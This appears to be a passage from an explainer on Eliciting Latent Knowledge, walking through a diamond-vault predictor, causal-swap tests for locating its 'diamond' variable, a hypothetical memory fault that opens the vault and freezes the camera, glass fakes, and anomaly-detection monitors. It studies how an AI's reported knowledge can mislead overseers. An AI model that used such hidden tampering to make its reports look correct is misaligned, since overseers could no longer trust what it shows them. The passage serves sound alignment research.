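Staged thefts would expose the rival. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator might exploit one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, one that the observers never think to check, and would still know the right label. Some knowledge that the observers lack is essential. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone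 has hacked the camera and stolen it. The rival has the same value in both worlds, so a variable whose value differs between them can't be the rival. But the camera variable differs too, so a difference alone doesn't identify the diamond variable.

Once the owners have a good match for $K$, they can also repair the camera inside the predictor by copying the value of $K$ from a safe run into a suspicious one. If the suspicious run was a hidden theft, the predicted footage changes to show an empty pedestal. No probe could make this repair, and nobody has to label the suspicious run first.

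### A rival that passes every test people can run

All of this relies on people understanding the kinds of theft and tampering involved. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows and corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Suppose that one such fault both opens the vault and freezes the camera's picture. Let $M$ be 1 when the fault occurs, and let $B$ be 1 when no method known to people has removed the diamond. Inside the predictor,

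$$D = [B = 1 \text{ and } M = 0], \qquad \text{image} = [D = 1 \text{ or } K = 0 \text{ or } M = 1].$$

In every run that people can judge, including the staged thefts, $M$ is 0. In those runs $B$ and $D$ are equal, and swapping one has the same effects as swapping the other, so both score 100% however many runs the owners collect. When the fault occurs, $D$ is 0 but $B$ is still 1, so owners who have matched their concept to $B$ will read that the diamond is safe. Repairing the camera doesn't prevent this error, because $K$ doesn't cause it.

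The candidates give different results when the owners copy a value from the run with the fault into a safe run. If they copy $D$, the footage shows an empty pedestal, and if they copy $B$, it shows a diamond. The owners can do both swaps, but they can't tell which image is correct unless they already know whether the diamond was gone. If they had both candidates, the disagreement would at least be a warning, but a search that uses only familiar runs need not return both.

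This is the same problem as the false description with two inputs that always agree, except that here the owners can't fix it by trying more inputs. Restricting the map doesn't help, because $B$ and $D$ are both ordinary variables that the predictor uses, and each could lie along its own direction. Preferring the simplest map might make things worse. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor that works at the level of atoms or fields may need a long, complicated translation to reach a human concept. If the predictor never computed $D$ as a separate variable, $B$ would be easier to find.

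Standards of error do not settle the matter either. Because the predictor also uses $M$, its footage is correct when the fault occurs, so training applies no penalty and no later prediction fails. Judged by the predictor's performance, $B$ is an accurate record that no familiar method has removed the diamond. $B$ is wrong only by the owners' standard, which is that it ought to be about the diamond.

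### What if the human model is wrong?

So far the owners' model has been right about every run they understood. But it has no variable for fakes, so it implies that a working camera shows a diamond only if one is there. We can replace the hidden theft with a run in which a thief leaves a convincing glass copy and the camera works normally. The predictor now has one variable for the diamond and another for "something on the pedestal looks like a diamond", and the second determines what a working camera shows.

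If the owners know about the copy, they label the run $D = 0$. Their model then predicts an empty pedestal, but the predictor shows a diamond even before any swap. The diamond variable passes seven of the nine swaps, and the "looks like a diamond" variable passes six. The owners can tell from the failures that their model has left something out.

If the owners don't know, they will reason from their own model that the diamond is there because the camera works and shows one. With that label, the "looks like a diamond" variable passes all nine swaps and the diamond variable passes only six. A search for the best match returns the "looks like a diamond" variable because the owners' model describes it exactly but is wrong about the diamond. A perfect score therefore doesn't confirm the human model if people used that model to produce the labels.

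Sometimes a search for a matching variable fails because the concept itself is flawed. Total cholesterol turned out to have no consistent effect on heart disease, so a network that predicted heart disease well might have no variable that plays the role of total cholesterol. Finding no match would then be the correct result, but it would look the same as failing to find a variable that does exist.

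Christiano and colleagues take this possibility further. The model that best predicts the footage may have no concept like "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could label only the footage itself. They compare this to being handed the program that simulates our universe. The right correspondence between its variables and everyday objects might be obvious once someone found it, but they admit that they can't yet say how people would recognise it. A forum post, *core assumptions of elk*, argues that the problem is solvable only if "diamond" is a natural abstraction for the predictor as well as for people. Otherwise, there may be no natural difference between translating the predictor's knowledge and simulating a person's beliefs.

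The owners could also aim for something narrower than finding the variable that means "diamond". *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, aims to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay from cases where it expects tampering to make the diamond appear to stay. In the memory-fault example, a monitor could raise an alarm because $M$, which was 0 in every familiar run, is now helping to produce the image of a diamond. Nobody would need to know what $M$ stands for, but harmless novelties would also set off the alarm.
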